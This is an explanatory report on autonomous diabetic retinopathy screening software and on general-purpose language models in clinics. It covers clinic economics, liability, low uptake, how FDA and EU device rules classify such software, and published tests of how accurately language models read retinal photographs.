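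Clinics can also benefit through quality measures. The National Committee for Quality Assurance tracks eye examination rates in a set of measures called HEDIS. It has changed the measure's wording so that an autonomous examination counts, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Medicare's incentive programme for clinicians has a similar measure, number 117. AEYE Health uses both measures as selling points because insurers increasingly link payment to them.

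These measures reward clinics for examining patients, but not directly for getting them to follow-up care. The nine ACCESS patients who had a positive result and never saw an eye care provider would have counted as examined. To protect patients' sight, a clinic would also need to spend money on phone calls and scheduling.

### When does a clinic break even?

A clinic has yearly fixed costs *F* for the camera, support and training, and a cost *v* for each examination, which covers staff time and any fee to the software company. If it receives a payment *r* per examination, it breaks even at

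$$n = \frac{F}{r - v}$$

examinations a year. As an illustration, assume that a $15,000 camera lasts five years and that support and training cost $2,000 a year, so that *F* is $5,000. Assume also that *v* is $25. These costs are round numbers chosen for the example, and a clinic should replace them with its own quotes. The payments come from the published rates above, except for the bonus.

| Situation | Average payment per examination | Examinations a year to break even |
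|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients only | $45.75 | 241 |
| Medicare, plus an assumed $10 quality bonus | $55.75 | 163 |
| Half Medicare, half private at 2.8 times the rate | $86.93 | 81 |
| Medicare only, with payment for just the 72% that give a result | $32.94 | 630 |

The last row covers the case where insurers don't pay if the software can't read the photographs. At Medicare's rate, unreadable photographs could affect a clinic's finances more than the cost of the camera.

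Mass General Brigham chose clinics with at least 500 patients with diabetes. If a third to a half of them miss the yearly examination, a clinic with 500 has roughly 170 to 250 patients to reach. A clinic of that size with only Medicare patients would have to test nearly all of them every year to cover the assumed costs.

The Boston clinics averaged about 200 examinations each over the whole project. At Medicare's rate, each clinic would have about $4,150 left after the assumed cost per examination. That is less than one year of fixed costs, which helps explain why the project needed a grant. A busier group of clinics in California did about 700 examinations in a year, and nearly a quarter were positive, according to Harvard Public Health.

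### Who answers for a missed case?

When a clinician misses disease in a photograph, the patient can hold the clinician responsible. With an autonomous system, no clinician interprets the photograph, and only the company can find out why the software made a mistake and correct it. This is the main argument for holding the company responsible for the software's errors.

The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, carry suitable insurance, and write this into their agreements with users. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for diagnostic errors in its contracts, according to Hanhart and colleagues. They call this exceptional, because most companies that sell medical AI disclaim liability and leave it with clinicians who have little control over the software.

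The cost of claims may be one reason other companies hesitate. A system as accurate as AEYE-DS was in its first trial would miss about nine cases per 1,000 patients. If one missed case in 200 led to a payout of $200,000, the expected cost would be $9 per examination, a fifth of what Medicare pays the clinic. Nobody has published real figures for such claims.

Even a contract in which the company promises to cover diagnostic errors does not cover every case. The contract is between the company and the clinic, so an injured patient could still sue the clinic, and the contract would then determine who pays. The company would probably refuse to cover a clinic that used an unlisted camera or tested someone already diagnosed with retinopathy. The promise also does not help a patient whom the software flagged correctly but nobody followed up.

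It is unclear whether a missed case within the error rate on the label counts as an error. Patients with such missed cases would receive compensation under a contract that covers every wrong result, but a claim that the product was defective might fail.

Hanhart and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the primary care clinician, the developer, or the ophthalmologist who never saw the patient would be liable if a system missed sight-threatening disease. Clinics therefore can't assume that a court would apply the American Medical Association's liability principle, and should read the liability clause before they buy a system.

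### How many people take the test

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, whose company competes with the makers of IDx-DR and EyeArt, write that those two systems account for less than 0.1% of US screenings. They cite a 2024 study by Shah and others at Stanford, which used records from 62 American healthcare organisations. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that 3,440 patients in that study had a record of code 92229 between 2021 and 2023, or 0.09% of all patients with diabetes.

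That figure is a share of patients, including the many who had no screening, so it doesn't directly support the company's statement. Among patients who had retinal imaging, the share was 2.2%. This overestimates the share for screening, because the imaging total includes OCT scans of people with known eye disease and leaves out ordinary eye examinations without photographs.

In the Stanford study, clinics used the test 58.6 times per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2023. If between half and two-thirds of patients had an eye examination that year, the test made up roughly 0.09% to 0.12% of examinations.

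The other calculation uses insurance claims. Wu and colleagues found 15,097 claims for retinopathy AI between January 2021 and June 2023, in a database that they estimate covers about 40% of US claims. Scaling up to all US claims gives around 15,600 examinations a year. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues estimate that about 40 million Americans have diabetes, so 20 to 27 million would have an eye examination each year, and AI would account for 0.06% to 0.08% of those examinations.

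The statement was therefore about right for 2021 to 2023, and other data support it. Manatt's analysis of Medicare records implies that fewer than 40,000 beneficiaries had the test in those three years. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, counted 14,133 uses of billable AI software among 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. Three-quarters of these were for one type of heart scan analysis, which leaves at most 3,558 retinal examinations.

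However, the company published its statement in August 2026, and use has probably grown since 2023. In a national sample of claims, Pajerowski (2026, *AI-Enabled Medical Devices*) found that the number of patients receiving any billable AI service each month rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. If AI retinal examinations grew at the same rate, they would now make up perhaps 0.2% to 0.3% of US screenings.

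The growth may be uneven. In the Stanford study, use of the AI test stayed almost flat between 2021 and 2023, while Wu and colleagues describe exponential growth over nearly the same period. More than 80% of the patients who had the AI test in the Stanford study lived in the South, and almost half were Black, compared with about a quarter of patients who had other imaging. A few organisations probably accounted for most of the tests, so the trend could change if one clinic group started or stopped using them.

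### Why so few clinics use it

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues attribute low use to the older products' accuracy below 90%, extra photographs, eye drops and bulky desktop cameras. Accuracy is the weakest part of this explanation, because EyeArt's sensitivity was above 94% in its trial and clinics hardly used it either. Few primary care doctors are likely to choose a test because of a difference of a few percentage points.

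Practical obstacles are a more convincing explanation for the software's limited use, and the 28% of examinations in Boston that gave no result support it. But remote screening by human readers also requires cameras and trained staff, and it grew by 185% between 2021 and 2023 in the Stanford study's records, though from a small base. So the need to photograph patients can't be the whole problem. Human readers may accept poorer photographs than the software does, and clinics that already send images to a reader have little reason to replace that service.

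A lack of insurance coverage doesn't explain the low use well either. Pajerowski found that 92229 is arguably the most widely contracted AI billing code. By March 2026, more than 234,000 provider organisations had agreed prices for at least one AI service, yet only about 1,000 clinicians a month billed for any of them in the claims sample. The sample doesn't include every claim, so the true number is higher, but the gap is too wide for the missing claims to matter much.

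The amount insurers pay explains the limited use of these systems better than whether they pay. A primary care clinic with a few hundred patients with diabetes may lose money at Medicare's rate, especially if many photographs are unusable. It must also connect the software to its medical records and find specialists who will take the referrals. Mass General Brigham had to do both at each of its 20 sites. Stanford's researchers also cite cost, low awareness, difficulty fitting the systems into existing work, and the need for FDA authorisation of specific cameras.

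AEYE-DS is a partial test of these explanations, since it needs one photograph per eye and has worked with a handheld camera since 2024. If the older systems' inconvenience was the main obstacle, use of AEYE-DS should be rising much faster than theirs. Insurance claims can't show whether it is, because clinics bill for all the products under the same code.

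## When does a language model used in a clinic count as a medical device?

Autonomous retinopathy systems are medical devices because their makers sell them to detect a disease. General-purpose language models are harder to classify because the same model can summarise a clinic visit, explain a lab result and describe a retinal photograph, and its developer may not have built it specifically for any of these tasks. US law classifies each function of the model separately, based on the function's purpose and inputs and on who receives the output.

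### Intended use

In US law, a device is, among other things, a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers this intention from labels, advertising and other company statements, and can also consider the product's design and distribution. According to the FDA's guidance on decision support, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software that analyses retinal images to decide who may enter a secure building is not a device. The same kind of analysis becomes a device function when the company sells it to look for disease.

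The FDA takes the same approach to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. It regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such, according to an FDA discussion paper quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A developer that sells a general assistant and doesn't promote it for medical use is therefore not normally selling a device, even if some doctors use it to help diagnose patients. Another company that builds a retinopathy detector on the same model is a device manufacturer and has to show that its finished product works.

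The rules are less clear between these two cases. A developer's terms of use might state that its model is not for diagnosis, while its advertisements show people asking it about their symptoms. The advertisements could count as evidence of a medical purpose, but the FDA has not explained how it would weigh them against the disclaimer. Its 2026 discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

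### The four tests

Some software with a medical purpose still falls outside the device rules. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes clinical decision support software if it passes all four tests. The table applies the tests to a retinopathy system and to a text-only assistant that answers doctors' questions.

| Test | What the software must do | Retinopathy system | Text-only assistant for doctors |
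|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system | Fails, because it analyses photographs | Passes if doctors enter only things like symptoms, written reports and single test results |
| Information | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient records, studies and guidelines | Fails, because the FDA doesn't treat image analysis as this kind of work | Passes if the information is of a well-understood and accepted kind |
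| Recommendation | Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic result | Passes if it offers options and leaves the decision to the doctor |
| Review | Enable the professional to check the basis of the advice, so as not to rely primarily on it | Fails, because the clinic acts on the result without anyone interpreting the photographs | Passes if it explains its sources and reasoning well enough |

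The input test is enough to make retinopathy software a device, even if the software is assistive and a clinician checks the result. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses an abnormality in an image and gives a clinician a ranked list of possible diagnoses, even though the clinician makes the choice. The agency also counts a picture taken for non-medical reasons as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, so using phone snapshots of an eye would not avoid the test.

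A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as ordinary medical information. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which measures glucose every few minutes, form a pattern, so software that analyses them fails the input test. The same assistant could therefore pass the test when a doctor types in one glucose result and fail it when a doctor pastes in a week of monitor readings.

The FDA treats written findings as information even when they describe an image. Its examples include a radiologist's report and a summary of the output of legally marketed image-analysis software. A text-only assistant could therefore take the result "more than mild diabetic retinopathy" from a cleared system, used according to its label, and list follow-up options for the doctor. The assistant does not analyse the photograph, and the FDA has already reviewed the software that does.

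Suppose a primary care doctor gives a language model a patient's age, recent blood sugar results and an eye specialist's written report, and asks how soon the patient needs another examination. The model lists the possible intervals and links each to the relevant guideline. It passes the input and information tests because it uses only accepted kinds of text. It passes the recommendation test because it gives a professional several options, and it probably passes the review test because the doctor can open the guideline and has time to read it.

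Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring excluded software back under the device rules, after a period for public comment, if the Secretary finds that a software function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA first published a final interpretation of the four tests in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). Critics, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, argued that the 2022 guidance added conditions that Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced it on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version on January 29 with a minor correction. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding and interprets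 the same statute.

The FDA still treats medical images as it did in 2022, so nothing changed for retinopathy systems. It did clarify that routine vital signs taken by staff at separate visits generally don't count as a pattern, which helps text assistants that work from ordinary patient records.

The most important change in the new guidance concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software fails the recommendation test because the FDA interprets the test as covering options, not a specific diagnosis or instruction. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. Regulators call this enforcement discretion. It covers, for example, software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

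Enforcement discretion is weaker than an exclusion because the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without a new law. The policy is also hard to apply to a language model, because whether an answer qualifies depends on the patient as well as the software. When a doctor asks about treatment, an answer that names only one option falls within the policy if only one treatment is reasonable for that patient, but outside it if three are. A developer that wants to avoid the device rules would have to make the model reliably mention reasonable alternatives whenever they exist.

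The guidance also gives examples that are close to what language models do. In one, software takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against this software as long as a professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, the FDA would regulate it.

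In the same example, the FDA would also regulate the software if it bases its diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. Most general-purpose models were trained on vast amounts of text, much of it unreliable. The guidance does not specify whether this condition applies to all of a model's training text or only to the documents it consults for a particular answer. If it applies to all the training text, few products built on general-purpose models could avoid regulation this way.

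The review test remains the hardest one for a text-only assistant. The FDA recommends that the product list its intended users and patients and the information it needs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and tested it. It should also show the doctor which facts about the patient affected the advice and which were missing. In one example, software ranks approved antidepressants using a database of clinical studies. It fails the test because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient.

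A language model can write an explanation for any answer, but that doesn't necessarily help a doctor check it. The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion, and a fluent one could make a wrong answer more convincing. Links to specific guideline passages are more useful because the doctor can compare the advice with its source. A company that builds on another developer's model may also struggle to describe the training data, because it may not know what they were. The FDA accepts other approaches that let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, but none of its examples shows what would be enough for a large language model.

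Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails the review test, however well its suggestions are explained. This is because the FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when they have little time. A general assistant will receive questions that are not urgent, such as how often to screen someone's eyes, as well as questions that may be, such as one about sudden loss of vision.

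### Five uses of a language model in a clinic

The table sorts five uses by their likely status under US device law.

| Use | Likely status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting visit notes | Usually not a device | Whether the software adds medical conclusions of its own |
| Answering a doctor's question | Not a device if it passes all four tests | Mostly the review test, and whether the answer gives options |
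| Advising a patient directly | A device if the company intends it for medical advice | The exclusion covers only advice to professionals |
| Reading a retinal photograph | A device if the company intends it for finding disease | The input test |
| Renewing a prescription | Probably a device if the software makes the clinical decision | Whether a clinician decides, and state law on prescribing |

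A program that drafts a doctor's notes from the audio of a visit does mostly clerical work. The Cures Act also excludes administrative software and some electronic records, and the FDA noted in its 2026 discussion paper that documentation tools may not be device functions. But if the draft suggests a diagnosis that the doctor didn't mention, that part is decision support and has to pass the four tests. Processing sound doesn't by itself make a program a device. One of the FDA's examples of a device analyses recordings of people coughing or reading sentences aloud to diagnose bronchitis. A program that only transcribes speech is very different, but one that also inferred depression from a patient's tone of voice would resemble the FDA's example.

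When a doctor asks a general question, such as which findings distinguish moderate from severe retinopathy, the answer is reference information, which the FDA lists among its examples of non-device functions. Questions about a particular patient are harder to classify, and the time frame of a prediction can change the result. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from routine data, but it would regulate similar software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

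If the product also accepts images, each function needs its own classification. The FDA allows one product to combine device and non-device functions, and it reviews the device functions. An assistant could therefore answer written questions without clearance but need clearance for a feature that the company promotes for interpreting retinal photographs.

The decision support exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals, so software that advises patients can't qualify. The guidance classes software that gives patients or caregivers medical recommendations as a device, though under older policies the FDA does not regulate some low-risk health and wellness tools. General chatbots often give people medical advice, yet MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. This is probably mostly because of their intended use. A narrower and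 perhaps safer health assistant may fall under the device rules while a general assistant can stay outside them, which gives companies a reason to avoid describing a medical purpose.

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a medical device app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), its developer describes it as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. A clinician sets the treatment plan, including the starting and maximum doses and the rules for changing them. Patients report their glucose readings by voice, text or a connected meter, and the app gives them instructions under that plan.

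UpDoc's language model handles the conversation but doesn't choose the dose, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* never mentions a language model. It describes fixed dosing logic and usability tests with patients and clinicians, and marks clinical studies as not applicable. UpDoc also has an authorised change control plan, which lets the company add languages or new sources of glucose data as long as the fixed dosing logic stays the same. None of the retinopathy systems is known to have such a plan.

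The clearance is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a model that gives its own medical advice. In September 2026, nine months after the agency cleared UpDoc, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. This is compatible with the UpDoc clearance if the department counts only products whose generated output performs the medical function, but the spokesperson did not explain this in the statement.

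A model that a company sells for reading retinal photographs would be a device, and if it screened for retinopathy in the same way as the existing systems, the FDA's special controls for retinal diagnostic software would probably apply to it. The rules are less clear when a doctor uploads a photograph to a general chatbot whose maker doesn't promote that use. The FDA regulates companies' products and generally leaves individual medical decisions to clinicians, so it has little basis for acting against the doctor. Whether device rules apply to the maker depends on whether the chatbot's design and the maker's statements show a medical purpose. Whether or not the FDA acts, the clinic would be relying on software with no cleared indications and no label giving its accuracy for this task.

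Prescription renewal falls under both device law, which covers the software, and state law, which determines who may prescribe. If the software only reminds a doctor that a renewal is due, or prepares an order for the doctor to check and sign, it resembles the reminders and order sets on the FDA's non-device list. If it decides on its own whether to renew, it is no longer giving a recommendation to a professional. Renewing the diabetes drug metformin, for example, can require a judgment about whether the patient's kidneys still work well enough.

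In January 2026, Utah announced a programme that let the company Doctronic use AI to renew some common prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first renewals in each group of drugs. The state could relax its own rules for the programme, but it could not exempt the company from federal device law. The FDA's discussion paper lists software that prescribes on its own as an example of a generative AI function, which suggests that the agency sees such software as potentially a device. The FDA has not settled whether a system that only applies a fixed renewal protocol would count.

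### The FDA's work on generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which gives advice but does not make rules, first met on November 20 and 21, 2024, to discuss how to test generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It met again on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, which are the products most people use.

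In September 2025, between the two meetings, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use, including those with generative AI (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). In its next major step, a discussion paper of August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for views on risk, testing, monitoring, and systems that carry out tasks on their own. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the discussion paper.

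The paper's main proposal for assessing risk is a grid with two axes. One is the severity of the consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. The other is how directly the software acts, with four levels:

- information that doesn't direct the user to do anything, such as a heart risk score
- information that directs an action, such as advice to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
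- fully autonomous action

Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would be low on the grid. Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care would be much higher, although the software only gives information in both cases. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions.

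The paper doesn't cover retinopathy systems because they don't use generative AI, but the grid shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". IDx-DR only tells the clinic to refer or rescreen the patient, which would count on the grid as information that directs an action. A language model that booked the referral itself would rank higher, even if it read the photograph the same way.

The grid helps assess risk, but it doesn't address the earlier question of whether a function is a device at all. Nor does it correspond to the existing device classes. A company could place its product on the grid and still not know whether it needs clearance.

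The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz thinks the paper's ideas for testing devices before sale fit existing processes, while those for monitoring them after sale may require new authority.

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to apply it only to software that meets the legal definition of a device. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible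 for the safety and performance of these devices. This matches the American Medical Association's position on autonomous systems, though a doctor who can review a text assistant's advice has more control over the outcome than a clinic that receives a retinopathy result.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that, as of early November 2026, the FDA planned to develop a policy but had not issued one. Formal rules could take a long time. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance followed years later. For now, companies have to rely on the four tests and on individual clearances. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that many companies are sticking to administrative tools and similar products that don't trigger the device rules.

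### State laws and lawsuits

US states regulate medical chatbots mostly through rules about disclosure and professional licensing, which can apply even when the software is not a device. Since 2025, California clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information have had to say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional reviews the message first. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars AI companies from implying that a chatbot's advice comes from a licensed health professional. In 2025, Illinois prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy, although licensed therapists can still use it for administrative work.

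States can also sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The first allegation doesn't depend on ChatGPT being a medical device. If it succeeds, states could hold companies responsible for some medical advice that the FDA doesn't regulate.

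### The European rules

The EU's MDR also goes by intended purpose and takes sales material into account, but it has no equivalent of the four American tests. EU guidance treats software as a device if it has a medical purpose, works for the benefit of individual patients and does more than store, send or simply search for data. Software that meets these criteria is a device even if a doctor can check the basis of its advice.

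The same product can count as a medical device in the EU but not in the United States. An assistant that lists treatment options for a particular patient and links to the guidelines could be exempt in the United States. In the EU, Rule 11 would probably put it in class IIa or higher, so a notified body would have to assess it. A tool that only finds passages in a textbook or only writes up what the doctor said would probably fall outside the device rules in both places.

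A general chatbot whose developer claims no medical purpose is usually outside the MDR, as it is outside FDA oversight. EU hospitals can also make devices for their own use under lighter rules, but they have to justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. A hospital that adapted a general model to read its own retinal photographs would find this difficult, since at least 13 systems already have a CE mark.

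The EU's AI Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, whether or not the models are used in medicine. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

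The European Commission enforces these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). But none of the duties requires a developer to show that its model gives accurate medical advice, so a model that misses most cases of retinopathy could still comply.

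When a company builds a retinopathy detector on another developer's general-purpose model, the developer has to meet the AI Act's general-purpose duties. The company has to get a CE mark for the detector and, from August 2028, meet the Act's high-risk duties. It can use the developer's documentation to explain how the underlying model works, but it still has to provide clinical evidence for the finished detector. If a doctor uploads a retinal photograph directly to the general-purpose model, and its developer claims no medical purpose, the general-purpose duties still apply, but nobody has to produce that clinical evidence.

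## Could a general-purpose language model be tested and cleared in the same way?

A company could test a language model in the same kind of trial as a retinopathy system if it sold the model for that one task. Clearing the whole model would be much harder, because IDx-DR and its successors met rules that only make sense for a product with one task. The FDA doesn't propose to clear whole models. According to Covington, the agency's 2026 discussion paper states that a manufacturer must evaluate its finished device, not the general model inside it.

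### What each requirement would demand

| Requirement | Retinopathy systems | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| One stated purpose | Detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no diagnosis of it, using a named camera | A separate statement for each medical task, and controls that keep the model within it |
| Fixed set of outputs | Refer, rescreen in 12 months, or insufficient quality | A short list of permitted answers, or an agreed way to score free text |
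| Reference standard | Expert grades of wide-field photographs, usually with OCT scans | The same for photographs; expert judgment for most advice |
| Locked version | Software fixed before the trial | The same model, instructions, settings and connected tools in the trial and in clinics |
| Variation between users | Repeat photographs by different novice operators | Repeated and reworded questions from different people |
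| Protocol for changes | A limit above which the company needs a new clearance | Notice of every change to the underlying model, and a fresh test after it |

Free text is the hardest part to test. IDx-DR has three possible results, so a trial can count how often each one is right, but scoring an open-ended answer takes more judgment. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the usual method, in which evaluators write a rubric and human reviewers or another language model score each answer against it. Evaluators can also check individual statements against a reference text to find invented ones. The score therefore depends on the rubric and the graders as well as on the model.

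A developer can avoid this problem by restricting the model's output to "refer" or "do not refer", but the model then becomes another product solely for retinopathy screening. It would also need a way to reject unsuitable images. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy* mentions a general model that found signs of glaucoma in a photograph of a cat's eye.

Keeping the version locked is difficult when a product relies on a model hosted by another company, because that company can change the model on its own. The FDA has asked for ideas on how to handle this, including contracts and technical controls. The consultancy Innolitics proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. The FDA also suggested a voluntary confidential file in which model developers would describe their training data and promise to give notice of updates, though it acknowledged that developers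 have little incentive to disclose much. A manufacturer that runs an openly available model on its own computers avoids most of this problem, since nobody else can replace the model.

Variation in a model's answers is a problem even when its version stays the same. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models*, gave six models 226 multiple-choice questions about retinal cases in June 2026, asking each question three times. For about 40% of the questions, one of a model's three answers differed from the other two, so any two runs agreed only about 73% of the time on identical input. In the IDx-DR repeatability study, 99.6% of results agreed, even though staff took new photographs each time.

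The comparison is rough, because multiple-choice questions offer more ways to disagree than a yes-or-no result, and many of these questions were difficult. But overall accuracy hardly changed between runs, so a company that reported only average accuracy would hide that the model got different questions wrong each time.

### How well language models read retinal photographs

General-purpose models can read retinal photographs, but in published tests they have been less reliable than dedicated systems. In *Simulating Clinical AI Assistance using Multimodal LLMs*, Barakat and Lotter (2025) tested the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small version of MedGemma, Google's open model for medical text and images. The study used two public image collections, IDRiD from India and Messidor-2 from France, and defined referable disease as moderate retinopathy or worse.

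In *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer models could tell photographs with any retinopathy from normal ones. The table shows both studies' results for models given no example images in their instructions. The sensitivity for GPT-5.2 was calculated from its published accuracy and specificity.

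| Model | Photographs | Target | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 103 from IDRiD | Referable | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 175 from Messidor-2 | Referable | 40% | 100% |
| MedGemma | 103 from IDRiD | Referable | 92% | 41% |
| MedGemma | 175 from Messidor-2 | Referable | 95% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 516 from IDRiD | Any retinopathy | About 67% | 99.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5 | 516 from IDRiD | Any retinopathy | 92.6% | 79.2% |

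GPT-4o missed some cases of advanced disease. Barakat and Lotter chose 35 French photographs for each of the five grades, so 105 showed referable disease and 70 of those showed severe or proliferative retinopathy. GPT-4o flagged only 42 photographs in total, so it missed at least 28 of those 70. In their own trials, IDx-DR and AEYE-DS flagged everyone with retinopathy at level 43 or above.

A lower threshold would not have fixed this. GPT-4o also gave each photograph a severity score, and the area under the curve for those scores was 0.75 on the French images and 0.78 on the Indian ones. Google's 2016 network reached 0.99 on photographs from the same French collection. In a clinic with 123 cases among 1,000 patients, a test with GPT-4o's sensitivity would miss 62 to 74 cases, while AEYE-DS would miss about nine at its trial accuracy.

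Newer models do better. Gemini 3 Flash classified 88.5% of the Indian photographs correctly without any examples, slightly ahead of MedGemma-1.5 at 88.2%. *Artificial intelligence-powered prediction of diabetic complications* reports that the older Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 84.1% on a similar task with the help of examples. Developers have released stronger models since Nouyed and colleagues ran their tests, and these could well be more accurate.

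But accuracy fell sharply on a second public collection, DeepDRiD, to 73.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 81.2% for MedGemma-1.5 and 61.0% for GPT-5.2. Labelling every photograph as diseased would have been 67.4% accurate, because about two-thirds of them showed disease. If GPT-5.2 again raised almost no false alarms, it detected only about 42% of the cases.

Models built for medical images also performed worse when the dataset changed. MedSigLIP, the image-reading part of MedGemma, reached 94.8% on the Indian collection after further training on it, but 80.2% on DeepDRiD. RETFound, which was trained specifically on retinal images, flagged nearly every DeepDRiD photograph, healthy or not. A specialised design therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will work on other datasets. The evidence for the cleared systems is stronger mainly because their makers tested them with the cameras that clinics use.

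*FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared many more models on ten public collections. For referable retinopathy, the average area under the curve was 0.65 for general-purpose language models, 0.84 for the MedGemma family and 0.85 for simple classifiers trained on the output of general image models. All the general-purpose language models were openly available, such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3, so the best commercial models might have scored higher.

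Restrepo and colleagues also measured calibration, or how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The average error was 0.43 for the general-purpose language models and about 0.2 for the other two groups. With an error that large, a clinic couldn't assume that nine in ten patients given a 90% probability of disease have it.

All these tests were easier than a device trial in some ways. The studies used existing collections of photographs instead of having novices photograph patients in a primary care clinic. Experts had graded those same photographs, so disease outside the picture didn't count as a miss. Some of the images may also have been in the models' training data. OpenAI doesn't disclose what GPT-4o was trained on, but MedGemma's developers did not use either of Barakat and Lotter's collections.

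Language models may be more useful for working with another system's findings. When Barakat and Lotter gave GPT-4o only MedGemma's written descriptions, without the photographs, its area under the curve rose to 0.91 on the Indian images and 0.96 on the French ones. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes DeepDR-LLM, which combines a retinal image system with a language model that uses the patient's history and test results. With its help, primary care doctors' accuracy for referable retinopathy rose from 81.0% to 92.3%.

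However, in this arrangement the language model might write a fluent justification for a wrong retinopathy result. When Barakat and Lotter gave GPT-4o deliberately wrong predictions and attributed them to another system with 90% sensitivity and specificity, GPT-4o's area under the curve fell to chance level, even though it also had the photographs.

### Doctors using language models

In the largest trial described here, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya to work with or without a language model in the electronic record. The tool read the officers' notes as they wrote them and offered advice, which they could ignore. Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

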